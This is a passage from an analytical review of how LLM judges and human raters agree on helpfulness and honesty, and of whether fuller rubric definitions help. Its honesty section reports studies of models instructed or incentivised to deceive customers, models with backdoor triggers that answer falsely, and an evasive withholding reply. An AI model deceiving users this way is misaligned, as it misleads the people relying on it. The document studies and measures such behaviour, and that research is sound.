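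A model that rated satisfaction without seeing the task or the agent's actions had much the same problem. On the airline tasks, 325 of the 523 conversations it rated as satisfying had failed. Judgments by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that took the company's policies into account matched success much more closely. An agent that grants a refund against the airline's rules may delight the customer, but only a rater who knows the rules can spot the failure. The rater's instructions and information seem to matter more here than whether the rater is a person or a model.

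### Asking the users themselves

Most raters in these studies are third parties who guess what a user would think. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) compared judges' guesses with the opinions of real users, who were researchers trying out a system that writes personalised research reports. Four judges received the same papers and other context as the users, a definition of each quality, and six worked examples, then predicted whether the user would like or dislike each output. The judges did no better than always answering "like", which would have been right about two thirds of the time because the test contained two liked outputs for every disliked one.

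The test was deliberately hard because one of the two liked outputs closely resembled the disliked one in style. Another person given the same papers might also have struggled. But these judges had far more information about the user than an ordinary judge prompt provides.

Some studies report "human satisfaction" without asking the users. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a DeepSeek model scored satisfaction with programming conversations from 1 to 5, and a manual review supported its scores in over 87% of cases. The reviewers looked for clues in the user's next message, such as thanks or a complaint about an error. These clues are reasonable evidence when they exist, but a user who gives up without replying doesn't leave any.

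### Dietitians, psychologists and physicians

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of model judges with professionals. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in their field and chose the better answer overall. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, and so did crowdworkers with no relevant training.

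| Raw agreement | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Between experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with crowdworkers | 80% | 80% |

Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by 4 percentage points in each field and lowered its agreement with the crowdworkers by the same amount. With 25 questions per field, a 4-point change may come from a single question.

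The raters' explanations suggest two reasons for the gap. The experts objected to inaccurate or harmful advice that GPT-4 overlooked, which is a difference in knowledge. GPT-4 also tended to call an answer clearer when it was more detailed, while the experts preferred short and simple explanations. One psychologist pointed out that too much information could worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The disagreement over detail looks more like a difference in what "clear" means, although GPT-4's explanations may not reflect how it chose.

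OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025) scores medical replies against lists of criteria written by physicians, rather than asking whether each reply is helpful overall. A model grader decides whether a reply meets each criterion, and each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points. Physicians labelled some of the same replies so that OpenAI could check the grader.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, compares model graders with physicians on 52 of the English cases, using 852 physician labels. It measures agreement with balanced F1, which gives equal weight to agreement on "met" and on "not met". Perfect agreement scores 1, and labels assigned at random in the right proportions would score about 0.5. Model graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. The physicians were 0.27 below perfect agreement and the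 graders only 0.05 to 0.06 below the physicians, so most of the disagreement would remain if physicians did all the grading.

It is hard to tell what the physicians disagreed about. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians, so a disagreement usually has no majority. No physician labelled the same case twice, so nobody can separate slips from real differences of opinion.

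The choice of human standard also affects how good a grader looks. In the Japanese version, two physicians scored 0.756 against each other. One scored 0.858 and the other 0.898 against the final labels, which were set after their disagreements had been settled. *JHealthBench-L* tested candidate graders against those final labels but used 0.756 as its reference line, so a grader could reach that line and still score well below either physician. The physicians had an advantage, though, because the final labels drew on their own labels.

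Even a perfect grader can miss errors that a rubric doesn't cover. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a model inserted errors into answers to HealthBench questions, and other models graded the original and altered versions. The score can change only if the grader changes its verdict on a criterion, so an invented drug interaction wouldn't lower the score if no criterion concerned drug interactions. A high score therefore means that the answer contained what the physicians who wrote the rubric thought to ask for, which isn't quite the same as being correct or helpful.

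### Strict judges and lenient experts

Goel and colleagues' study of research plans shows how far model judges and experts can diverge over a single criterion. They trained a model to write plans for machine-learning research, then recruited 25 experts in the field, from graduate students to senior practitioners. For each of 100 research goals, three experts compared the trained model's plan with the original model's, then checked both against ten rubric items, such as a requirement that the proposed method work without manual intervention. Experts had 45 minutes for each assessment.

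Three judges did the same task. The first column below shows how often each judge preferred the plan that most of the experts preferred. The other two columns concern rubric items for the trained model's plans.

| Judge | Same preferred plan | Agreed when experts said "satisfied" | Agreed when experts said "not satisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 29.3% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 45.5% | 89.2% |
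| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 96.2% |

The judges hardly ever accepted an item that the experts had rejected, but they rejected most of the items that the experts had accepted. This pattern is consistent with the judges having a stricter threshold. The figures imply that the experts accepted about 84% of the items and GPT-5-Thinking about 25%. With those rates, Cohen's kappa couldn't have exceeded 0.12, even if the experts had accepted every item that GPT-5-Thinking accepted. The actual kappa was 0.10, so a difference in threshold alone can explain nearly all of the poor agreement. But the experts answered only yes or no, so their labels can't show whether they would have ranked the same quarter of the items highest.

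The experts were told to be strict and to reject an item if the plan had "any weaknesses relevant to this rubric item", but they tended to accept items that a plan addressed imperfectly. If the written rule sets the standard, the judges may have applied it more faithfully than the experts did. However, almost every research plan has some weakness, and an experienced researcher may reasonably have taken the rule to mean only weaknesses that matter. Goel and colleagues think the two groups probably interpreted partial fulfilment differently.

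*ClinConsensus* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medicine. GPT-5.1 and a judge aligned with physicians' labels graded 11 models' answers to Chinese clinical questions, and GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for every model. But Goel and colleagues found that smaller models were often too lenient as graders, and they made their own grader stricter by telling it to list a plan's weaknesses first.

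They also report that judges agreed with experts more on objective criteria than on subjective ones. Raw agreement was 78% to 84% on which plan better addressed the requirements, compared with 50% to 66% on which was clearer to execute. Correcting for chance removes that pattern. GPT-5-Thinking's kappa was 0.33 on both criteria, and Claude's was −0.09 on requirements but 0.22 on clarity. The experts favoured the trained model on requirements 77% of the time, so a judge could reach high raw agreement on that criterion just by favouring the same model.

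The judges' agreement with one another is better evidence for the contrast. When they graded individual rubric items, their kappa was 0.57 to 0.63 on whether the plan covered everything the item mentioned, but only 0.20 to 0.35 on whether the plan had a well-justified rationale or overlooked flaws.

### Agreement on more concrete traits

If abstract words cause some of the disagreement, judges and people should agree more about traits that are easier to observe. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 crowdworkers and three model judges rate 300 chatbot replies on five traits. The traits included guardedness (caution and a tendency to refuse ambiguous requests), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), and responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with them), which is the closest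 to helpfulness.

The judges' ratings of individual replies correlated with people's at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. The table uses intraclass correlations, which measure agreement and equal 1 when it is perfect.

| Trait | Among people | Between people and judges |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.16 |
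| Deference | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The two traits that are easiest to see in a text come first. Contreras treats this order as a description rather than a tested law, and it would be hard to establish more than that with only five traits.

Noise in the human ratings explains part of the pattern. Even a perfect judge can't be expected to correlate with the ratings above the square root of their reliability, which is given in the table's first column. That limit is about 0.66 for guardedness, 0.45 for deference and 0.42 for responsiveness. The judges came close to the limit for guardedness and reached it for responsiveness, but fell far short for deference. They also disagreed with each other about deference, perhaps because it depends on unstated expectations about conversation.

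The result for responsiveness is encouraging, but people agreed so little about it that reaching the limit doesn't prove much. Contreras also chose the 300 replies to cover the full range of the judges' scores, which tends to raise agreement.

Another of Contreras's results suggests that models may apply their own standard of helpfulness. The 25 models that wrote the replies also answered questionnaires about themselves. Their self-described responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings of their behaviour, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings (0.26 after correcting for noise). Training may have taught models a common standard of how a good assistant sounds, which they use to describe themselves and grade others. The evidence is thin, because the difference between the two correlations was barely significant and would not remain so after correcting for testing five traits.

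### When people disagree too

People also disagree about helpfulness, so perhaps a judge need only agree with them about as often as they agree with each other. By that test, the judges in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* did well. Two crowdworkers rated each of 175 pairs of conversations and agreed with each other 47.4% of the time. Two model judges agreed with the crowdworkers 59.0% of the time on average. Both crowdworkers agreed on an answer that a judge rejected in fewer than 5% of the pairs.

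But the judges didn't match the spread of human ratings. The crowdworkers called the two conversations "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, while Gemma 4 gave that answer for 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini for 7.4%. A judge that almost never gives a tie reports a preference where many people have none. A fair test of the argument would compare the whole distribution of answers as well as the rate of agreement.

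People sometimes agree with one another more than model judges do. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models scored 25 items from each of six benchmarks. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the students' average scores had a reliability of 0.90, compared with 0.63 for the models. Correcting for panel size gives about 0.43 for a single student and 0.22 for a single model.

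The two panels' agreement coefficient was 0.52 on MT-Bench and 0.86 on a toxicity benchmark. But their average scores were closer on MT-Bench, differing by 8.5% of the scale, compared with 13% on toxicity. The MT-Bench answers probably varied less in quality, and agreement coefficients fall when the answers being rated vary little. A low coefficient for helpfulness can therefore make judges and people seem further apart than they are.

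Researchers who want a judge to match human disagreement must also choose which humans it should match. Szymanski and colleagues' GPT-4 judge would score well if compared with crowdworkers but poorly if compared with dietitians. For the tone of a booking assistant, the range of ordinary users' opinions is a sensible target, because helpfulness there may just be what users like. But a judge of diets for people with kidney disease could match a panel perfectly and still be unsafe. If half the panel approved a dangerous diet, the judge would match them by approving it half the time.

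## Honest, truthful and deceptive

A chatbot that recommends a dangerous diet to someone with kidney disease has given bad advice, but it is not necessarily dishonest, because it may have repeated an error from its training data. To call the reply dishonest, a rater needs to know both the medical facts and whether the model would have answered differently if nothing had pushed it towards this answer.

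### Four words that come apart

Speakers are honest if they say what they believe, and truthful if what they say is true. They are calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 claims they make with 80% confidence turn out to be true. They are candid if they don't leave out what matters to the listener. If a rubric uses only the word "honest", raters can take it to mean truthful, calibrated or candid.

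Suppose a buyer asks an estate agent whether the cellar of a house floods. For any two of the four qualities, the agent's answer can have one without the other.

| Has | Lacks | The agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Truth | Says the cellar is dry, trusting a survey that got it wrong |
| Honesty | Calibration | Sincerely claims to be 95% sure it is dry, but a third of the cellars the agent is that sure about flood |
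| Honesty | Candour | Says "I've never seen water down there", without adding "I've never been down there" |
| Truth | Calibration | Is certain about every cellar, is right about this one, and is wrong about half the others |
| Truth | Candour | Says the cellar is dry today, which it is, but not that it floods every winter |
| Calibration | Candour | Gives accurate odds of a flood, but not the news that no insurer will cover one |

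A speaker can also be truthful without being honest. For *Beyond Belief*, a study of misinformation, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models write misleading stories about recent events. They kept the stories that one of the models, GPT-4o-mini, rated as believable and likely to spread. Two people checked 150 of these and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. A rater who checked only accuracy would have called most of these stories honest, although the models were following instructions to mislead.

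Calibration is a separate problem for raters because it is a property of many answers taken together. A rater who grades a single reply can tell whether it sounds confident, but not whether the model is usually right when it sounds that way.

### What raters use in place of belief

The text of a reply doesn't show what the model believed, so raters rely on what they can see, such as whether the claim is accurate, how sure it sounds and how much it hedges. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) collected replies from models that they had either told to give false answers or placed in situations where misleading someone would benefit the model. They gave the judge, GPT-5-Nano, the question, the correct answer and the model's written reasoning, as well as the reply.

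The judge's rubric reserves "deceptive" for cases where the judge can identify who would be misled, what false belief they would form, and what evidence shows that the model misled them deliberately. It also lists ten innocent explanations, including ordinary error, and warns the judge not to infer deceit from confident wording alone.

Student volunteers labelled some of the replies under a different definition, which counted a reply as deceptive if it left the reader with a misleading impression. They were instructed not to infer intent. They saw the model's reasoning, but their materials didn't include the correct answer.

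The judge still agreed well with the human raters. They agreed with 94% of its "deceptive" labels, and it found 89% of the replies they had labelled deceptive, for an F1 score of 0.916 on that class. This score overstates the agreement, because the published figures imply that the raters called about 68% of the replies deceptive, and a judge that called every reply deceptive would have scored 0.81. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at about 0.75, which is still good.

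The visible reasoning may explain why two different definitions gave such similar labels. If a model writes out a plan to mislead someone and then follows it, the reply is deceptive under both definitions. Asad and colleagues also left out replies that people had labelled unclear, which probably removed many borderline cases.

Three more judges then applied the same rubric to 600 replies. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.39 to 0.80, and most of that spread came from one judge. The published agreement figures imply that GPT-5-Nano called 50% of the replies deceptive, Claude Sonnet 5 about 47%, GPT-5.6 Luna about 45%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash only about 25%.

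Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna also gave the label to almost every reply that Gemini called deceptive, so Gemini seems to have had a higher threshold for the same concept. The lowest kappa, 0.39, was between Gemini and GPT-5-Nano. They called 25% and 50% of the replies deceptive, respectively, so their kappa couldn't have exceeded 0.50 even if they had ranked the replies identically. Under the rubric, judges should withhold the label when the evidence is unclear, but each judge has to decide how clear it must be. Nobody labelled all 600 replies by hand, so the comparison can't show which judge's threshold is closest to that of human raters.

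Tone was a poor guide to deception. The volunteers rated how confident each reply sounded on a 10-point scale, and the replies they judged deceptive averaged 7.44, compared with 7.85 for the rest. Confidence may still make deception more effective. In another task, people compared two deceptive replies and chose the one more likely to influence them. In 37 of the 47 comparisons that weren't ties, they chose the reply that the model had described as the one it could defend more firmly.

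A more direct approach is to ask the model how likely its own answer is to be correct, as Asad and colleagues did with each model they tested. In one set of scenarios with no instruction to lie, Qwen3-32B's estimates averaged 0.35 for replies that the judge flagged as deceptive and 0.81 for the others. For GPT-OSS-20B, the averages were 0.78 and 0.76, though the first covers only 27 replies. Some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely when a trigger appeared also rated their false answers as probably true. These self-reports are useful evidence for some models, but they may be no more honest than the answers, since the same model produces both.

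Some rubrics are explicitly about impressions. In the misinformation study, GPT-4o-mini scored how credible each story would feel to an average reader, and two people rated 180 of the stories for trustworthiness on a 5-point scale. The judge's scores correlated with the average human ratings at only 0.22.

The judge and the annotators seem to have differed because they found different things trustworthy, not just because the human ratings were noisy. The two people gave the same rating to 46% of the stories (kappa 0.35), and one averaged 3.53 while the other averaged 2.75. Comparing stories largely removes such differences in threshold, and when two annotators chose the more trustworthy of two stories, they agreed on 87% of 200 pairs (kappa 0.79). Even so, the judge's scores predicted the choices they agreed on only modestly, at 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The disagreement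 is about trustworthiness rather than honesty, since a good lie feels trustworthy too, but it is still a reason not to let raters label honesty by feel.

### Hedging

Suppose a chatbot writes that a company's shares "may carry some risk". This hedge is appropriate if the chatbot knows nothing about the company, but evasive if its instructions include a notice that the company is insolvent.

Anthropic's 2022 instructions to crowdworkers favoured humility on sensitive questions, while *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) treats hedging as a possible form of manipulation. Its method draws on Information Manipulation Theory, which holds that people mostly deceive each other by mishandling true information rather than inventing falsehoods.

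A model first splits the background facts into single statements and gives each a weight from 1 (peripheral) to 3 (decisive). It then scores how the reply treats each fact in four respects: omission, distortion, deflection to another subject, and obscurity. Hedging counts as obscurity when it clouds the meaning, as do jargon and euphemism. Each score runs from 0 to 1. If $m_i$ is the average of the four scores for fact $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the reply's deception index is

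$$M = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the estate agent knows that the cellar floods every winter (weight 3) and that it has new shelves (weight 1), and tells the buyer only about the shelves. The flooding scores 1 for omission and perhaps 0 in the other three respects, for an average of 0.25. The index is then 3 × 0.25 / 4, or about 0.19, which looks low given that the agent hid the one thing the buyer asked about. Cai and colleagues also tested using the worst of the four scores instead of the average, which would give 0.75. Whether the agent counts as deceptive could easily depend on that choice and on the cut-off.

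Raters have some reason to distrust vague wording. Kanaan and colleagues asked two models for misinformation and compared it with what the models wrote on the same topics under neutral prompts. Vague phrases such as "many residents", "some experts" and "in recent months" appeared 0.9 to 1.7 times per paragraph in the misinformation and never in the neutral text. But an honest writer who doesn't know how many residents complained will also write "many residents".

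None of these studies had people and model judges label the same claim with and without a hedge, so we don't know whether the two groups treat hedging alike. A good test would keep the hedged sentence fixed and change what the model knew. A rater who gave the same label in both cases would be responding to the wording rather than to honesty.

### Two definitions of deception, one set of replies

Omission is the hardest kind of deception to label consistently. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested models that played workplace assistants. Each model received background facts, one of them embarrassing or confidential, and then a question from a user. GPT-4o, which could see the same facts, judged the replies.

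The researchers compared two prompts for this judge, an older one with only two labels and a newer one that added "ambiguous". The newer prompt defined a deceptive reply as an attempt to make the reader believe "at least one statement which is not supported by the context", including by omitting important details. GPT-4o labeled 23.5% of 200 Llama-3.1-8B replies deceptive with the older prompt and 30.0% of the same replies with the newer one.

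The two prompts produced different labels for 27 of the replies. A person who couldn't see either label judged 11 of these truthful, 9 deceptive and 7 ambiguous. The newer prompt's labels matched this person's on 15 replies and the older prompt's on 10, although the older prompt could not match the ambiguous ones. The newer prompt's labels were also closer to the person's on replies from two further-trained versions of the model, and Hollinsworth and colleagues reasonably preferred it.

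The older prompt, however, came closer to the person's count of deceptive replies. Among the 27 disputed replies, the person called 9 deceptive, while GPT-4o called 18 deceptive with the newer prompt and 5 with the older one. If the person would have accepted the labels on which both prompts agreed, the overall rate of deception would be 25.5%, closer to the older prompt's figure. A judge can therefore match a person on more individual replies and still give a worse estimate of how often a model deceives. Only one person labelled these few replies, so the example doesn't show how common this is.

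One worked example in the newer prompt is a borderline case that the prompt labels truthful. A user asks whether a virtual reality system is ready to launch and safe for long sessions. According to an internal memo, final testing caused hallucinations in 5% of users, and the company has postponed the launch indefinitely. The chatbot replies that it can't share specifics, that the company is still evaluating its latest test results, and that the user should wait for tomorrow's announcement.

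It isn't candid. One defence is that it openly declines to answer, and Asad and colleagues' rubric also says that openly withholding information isn't deceptive. But "still evaluating" suggests the question is open, when the company already knows enough to have called off the launch. A strict rater could call that deceptive under the prompt's definition.

### Giving raters the facts

Raters might agree more about honesty if they didn't have to guess what the speaker knew. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a benchmark built on this idea. A model acts as a customer-service agent for a company that would save money by denying a customer something, such as a refund. Before the conversation, the same model answers a neutral question about whether the customer is entitled to it. The researchers score only the cases where the model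 answers that question correctly.

The judge then reads the conversation alongside the policy and the customer's record, and must quote any false claim word for word. A program checks that the agent wrote the quoted words. The judge therefore looks for false claims without having to decide what the model believed. MASK, an earlier benchmark, similarly separates honesty from accuracy. It first elicits a model's belief, then tests whether the model's statements under pressure contradict that belief.

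The researchers used only judges that passed a test. Two people labelled 60 conversations and settled their disagreements. To pass, a judge had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70 on each half of the set, and people could reject no more than 15% of its lie labels. GPT-5.1 passed with kappas of 0.80 and 0.83, and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 0.84 and 0.92. Three other judges failed on the first half, with kappas of 0.58 to 0.64, but reached 0.86 to 1.00 on the second.

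Such large swings suggest the halves were too small to rank the judges reliably. With 30 conversations, half of them containing lies, changing a single label moves kappa by about 0.07. The two judges also weren't interchangeable, even though both passed. When they graded the same conversations from three models, the lie rates they reported differed by about 7 percentage points on average, or 5 after excluding output that the program couldn't read.

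The table compares the kappas from all five studies.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | What they had besides the reply | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Two experts in AI deception | The scenario and its facts | 0.84 |
| *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* | GPT-5.1 with people | The policy and the customer's record | 0.82 |
| Asad and colleagues | GPT-5-Nano with people | The model's reasoning; the judge also had the correct answer | About 0.75 |
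| Hollinsworth and colleagues | GPT-4o with human labels | The facts given to the model | 0.72 |
| Asad and colleagues | Four judges, in pairs | The model's reasoning and the correct answer | 0.39 to 0.80 |
| Kanaan and colleagues | Two people | Nothing | 0.35 |

In the table, the raters with no facts agreed least, which fits the idea, but they also answered a different question, about how trustworthy a story would feel, on a scale with more options. A proper test would give the facts to one group of raters and withhold them from another, and none of the studies did this. Asad and colleagues gave all four of their judges the correct answer, yet Gemini applied the label half as often as GPT-5-Nano.

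The customer-service study offers a better comparison because one judge assessed several things in the same conversations. Besides false claims, the judge recorded whether the agent pressured the customer, for example by mentioning deadlines or scarcity. In early checks, the judge and people disagreed about pressure in roughly a third of cases, and the researchers dropped that label from their results. Claims could be checked against the policy and the record, but neither defined how much pressure was too much.

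To identify a lie, a judge also needs to know what the model believed about the specific claim. Asad and colleagues gave their judges the truth, which isn't necessarily what the model knew. The customer-service researchers checked what the model knew, but only about the entitlement itself. If an agent passed this check and then invented a fee, the check wouldn't show whether the agent believed the fee was real. When agents had an incentive but no instruction to deceive, they still told the customer about the entitlement at some point in about a third of the conversations with lies, so those lies may have concerned something else. Honest mistakes probably explain few of these cases, because the same models made false claims in at most 2.1% of conversations when they had no incentive.

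Supplying the facts therefore seems to help more with outright false statements than with omissions, where raters must also judge how much the speaker should have told the listener. Two raters who both know that the cellar floods every winter, and that the estate agent knows it too, will agree that "it never floods" is a lie. If they still disagree about whether "it's dry today" is honest, their disagreement isn't about the facts, so by Chalmers's test they mean different things by "honest".

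## Whether a fuller definition brings raters together

If two raters disagree about whether a seller's answer "it's dry today" is honest, the rubric's writer could settle the case by adding one sentence, such as "An answer is dishonest if it leaves out a known defect the buyer asked about." With enough such rules, raters might agree on almost everything. On this view, raters disagree because the rubric isn't detailed enough, and adding detail will resolve the disagreement.

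In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) argue that when two models from different companies read the same short definition and label a conversation differently, the definition is incomplete and each model has relied on habits from its training. They say a majority vote would hide the gap, and that the writer should instead find the passage that allowed both readings and add a ruling. Both work at Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells security tools for AI.

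The claim that a fuller definition brings raters together only makes sense for fixed-rule labelling, where everyone is supposed to apply the same belief. Even there, a longer definition could make models agree with each other without making people do the same, or without bringing models closer to people.

### Definitions of 300 lines

Berlin and Swanda tested long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. The harassment definition is more than 300 lines long. A conversation counts as harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The definition lists what each criterion includes and excludes, with worked examples and guidance on how readily to flag uncertain cases. Raters label the user's intent separately from the content of the conversation, so they don't have to choose between judging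 the request and judging the reply.

An AI model does most of the drafting. Several other models use the document's current text to label real conversations. When they disagree, a model traces the disagreement to a passage and proposes an amendment, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. As in case law, each disputed conversation adds a ruling to the document.

To measure the effect, Berlin and Swanda had six models label 1,200 conversations per category from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the long one. They weighted the results to reflect how rare harmful conversations are. With the short definition, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed about harassing intent in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations. With the long definition, they disagreed in 0.4, a 57-fold fall. Disagreement fell in all 30 such comparisons,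 and this was the largest fall. The smallest, from 2.5 to 1.7, was between Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hateful content.

Part of the improvement probably comes from making the label rarer. The long definition excludes fiction without a real target and hostility towards the chatbot, and it allows a harassment flag only when every element is "unambiguously present". If two models each flag 2 conversations in 1,000, they can disagree on at most 4, even if they never flag the same one. Berlin and Swanda report raw disagreement, and correcting for chance might make the improvement look much smaller.

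Still, a longer definition is meant in large part to supply exclusions like these. Raters using the one-paragraph version could reasonably disagree about whether a user who swears at a chatbot is harassing anyone. The long version says this isn't harassment, because a chatbot isn't a real target.

### Three people and three models with the same document

Four human annotators also read the full document and labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Berlin and Swanda compared three of the annotators with three models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The table shows how often each trio was not unanimous about intent, with the approximate number of conversations in brackets.

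| Category | Three people, per 1,000 | Three models, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 (17) | 37.9 (15) |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 (118) | 84.2 (33) |
| Hate speech | 23.0 (9) | 13.5 (5) |

For harassment, the models' advantage is about two conversations. The gap is large for non-violent crime, but it may come mostly from one kind of request. Berlin and Swanda report that three of the four annotators didn't flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free, and they mention 100 similar cases. If the annotator who did flag them was among the three in the comparison, those cases make up most of the 118 conversations the people disagreed about. That would leave only 18 or so other disagreements, which could well be fewer than the models had.

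The long definition lists piracy as a crime, so those three annotators misapplied it. Berlin and Swanda suggest that they relied on an intuition that piracy isn't really a crime, and argue more generally that a document this long is more than a person can keep in mind while labelling. Annotators also tended to treat the categories as mutually exclusive. For example, some didn't label a conversation as non-violent crime because it seemed to belong under financial harm. The models assessed one category at a time and did not have this problem.

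The annotators didn't label the conversations with the short definition, so the study can't show whether the long one helped them. But detail can help people a great deal, as it did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hateful posts. Berlin and Swanda accept that better training would probably have prevented some of the annotators' mistakes, but say retraining people every time the document changes would cost too much.

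The larger problem is that Berlin and Swanda, who were responsible for the document, also decided what counted as a mistake. In 91 cases, most of the people gave a different label for intent from most of the models. Berlin and Swanda examined all of these cases and described two systematic failures by the annotators. Their review is a reasonable check on whether raters followed the document, but it is weaker evidence that the models' labels were better in any other sense. A model also helped write the document, which may have made it easier for models to follow.

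One of the disputed requests was for a convincing bomb threat. Two of the four people called it harassment, but it isn't harassment under the document because the threat has no identifiable target. Another was for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was inflated. One person called it hate speech and three didn't. Berlin and Swanda concede that the document doesn't address genocide denial, so this disagreement did reveal a gap in the document.

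### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

At Cisco, a person approves each amendment and can steer the definition towards what the company wants. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested what happens without that person. They fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance and published the results in October 2026.

Han and Kim took the rating guidelines of three existing benchmarks and split each into small criteria. Five judges, three of them Claude models, assessed a set of practice items on every criterion. Han and Kim then picked the criteria on which pairs of judges disagreed most often and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite each one once. They gave it items on which the judges had disagreed, along with the judges' reasons, but no human ratings. Where possible, they attached examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed.

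Almost any edit might improve a rubric, for instance by adding an example. Han and Kim therefore made a control version in which the same editor, with the same instructions, rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest. If the control had helped as much, the judges' disagreements would have been useless as a guide to which clauses needed work.

The table shows the results on news summaries, which three experts had already rated. Krippendorff's alpha measures how much the judges agree with one another beyond chance. Kendall's tau measures how similarly the judges' average scores and the experts' average scores rank the summaries. It equals 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

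| Rubric | Among judges (alpha) | With experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original guideline | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Split into a list of criteria | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| List with disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| List with randomly chosen clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 over the original and 0.074 over the control. The judges' disagreements were therefore a useful way to find clauses worth rewriting, if the aim is to make judges agree. Agreement with the experts changed by −0.007, with an uncertainty range of −0.037 to 0.021, so there may have been a small loss or a small gain.

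Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor could see that judges interpreted a clause differently, but not which interpretation the experts intended. Suppose some judges think a relevant summary must include the main events, and others think it must leave out the minor ones. If the editor rewrites the clause to specify one interpretation, the judges will agree. But if the experts intended the other, the judges will all be wrong in the same way.

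Tau measures rank agreement, so it also shows little about thresholds. The rewrite may have moved the judges' thresholds closer to the experts' or further from them without changing tau much.

The rewrites had no clear effect on the other two benchmarks. On HealthBench, agreement among judges fell by 0.012. Agreement with the physicians, measured by an F1 score that depends on thresholds, fell by 0.023, which wasn't significant after correcting for the nine tests Han and Kim had planned. On USR, a benchmark of conversational replies, agreement among judges rose by 0.027, less than the 0.05 Han and Kim had set as the smallest rise worth counting, and agreement with people barely changed.

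These null results are weak evidence against rewriting. The editor changed only 5 of HealthBench's 34 criteria. Those five covered 15% of the test items, and none gained an example. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several qualities.

On all three benchmarks, judges agreed slightly less with people after the editor rewrote the disputed clauses than after it rewrote randomly chosen ones. The largest difference was 0.022, and none was statistically clear. A developer who looked only at agreement among judges would have chosen the version with the disputed clauses rewritten every time. On this evidence, that version brought judges no closer to people than the other did, and may have left them further away.

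### What disagreement misses and what it catches

Judges can also make the same error, which a search for disagreements won't find. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does *not* include follow-up questions. In an early check, Han and Kim gave the judges a reply made up entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the reply should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met, without an explanation. The double negative is a fault in the criterion's wording, but comparing the two judges' verdicts would have shown only that they agreed.

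Some disagreements, though, come from how a model applies the rubric rather than from the rubric itself. In Berlin and Swanda's study, when the small model GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus, Nano had flagged the conversation 93% of the time. It seems to have reacted to harmful keywords without applying the rubric's exclusions, for example by treating fictional characters as real targets. Adding more exclusions wouldn't help if the model ignores the existing ones.

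Researchers can look for gaps in the graded models' behaviour as well as in the grades. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values, such as doing exactly what the user asks and giving sound business advice. They then looked for requests that models had handled very differently.

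Five of the models were OpenAI's, so the same Model Spec should have governed their replies. On requests where those five replied very differently, judges found that all five broke the Spec 5.1% of the time, compared with 1.1% on requests chosen at random. If five different replies all break the rules, there may be no reply that satisfies them. Zhang and colleagues found that two principles conflicted in some of these cases. Answering a risky question broke a safety rule, and refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions". More detail would help here only if it specified which principle takes priority.

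### Three judges with the whole Model Spec

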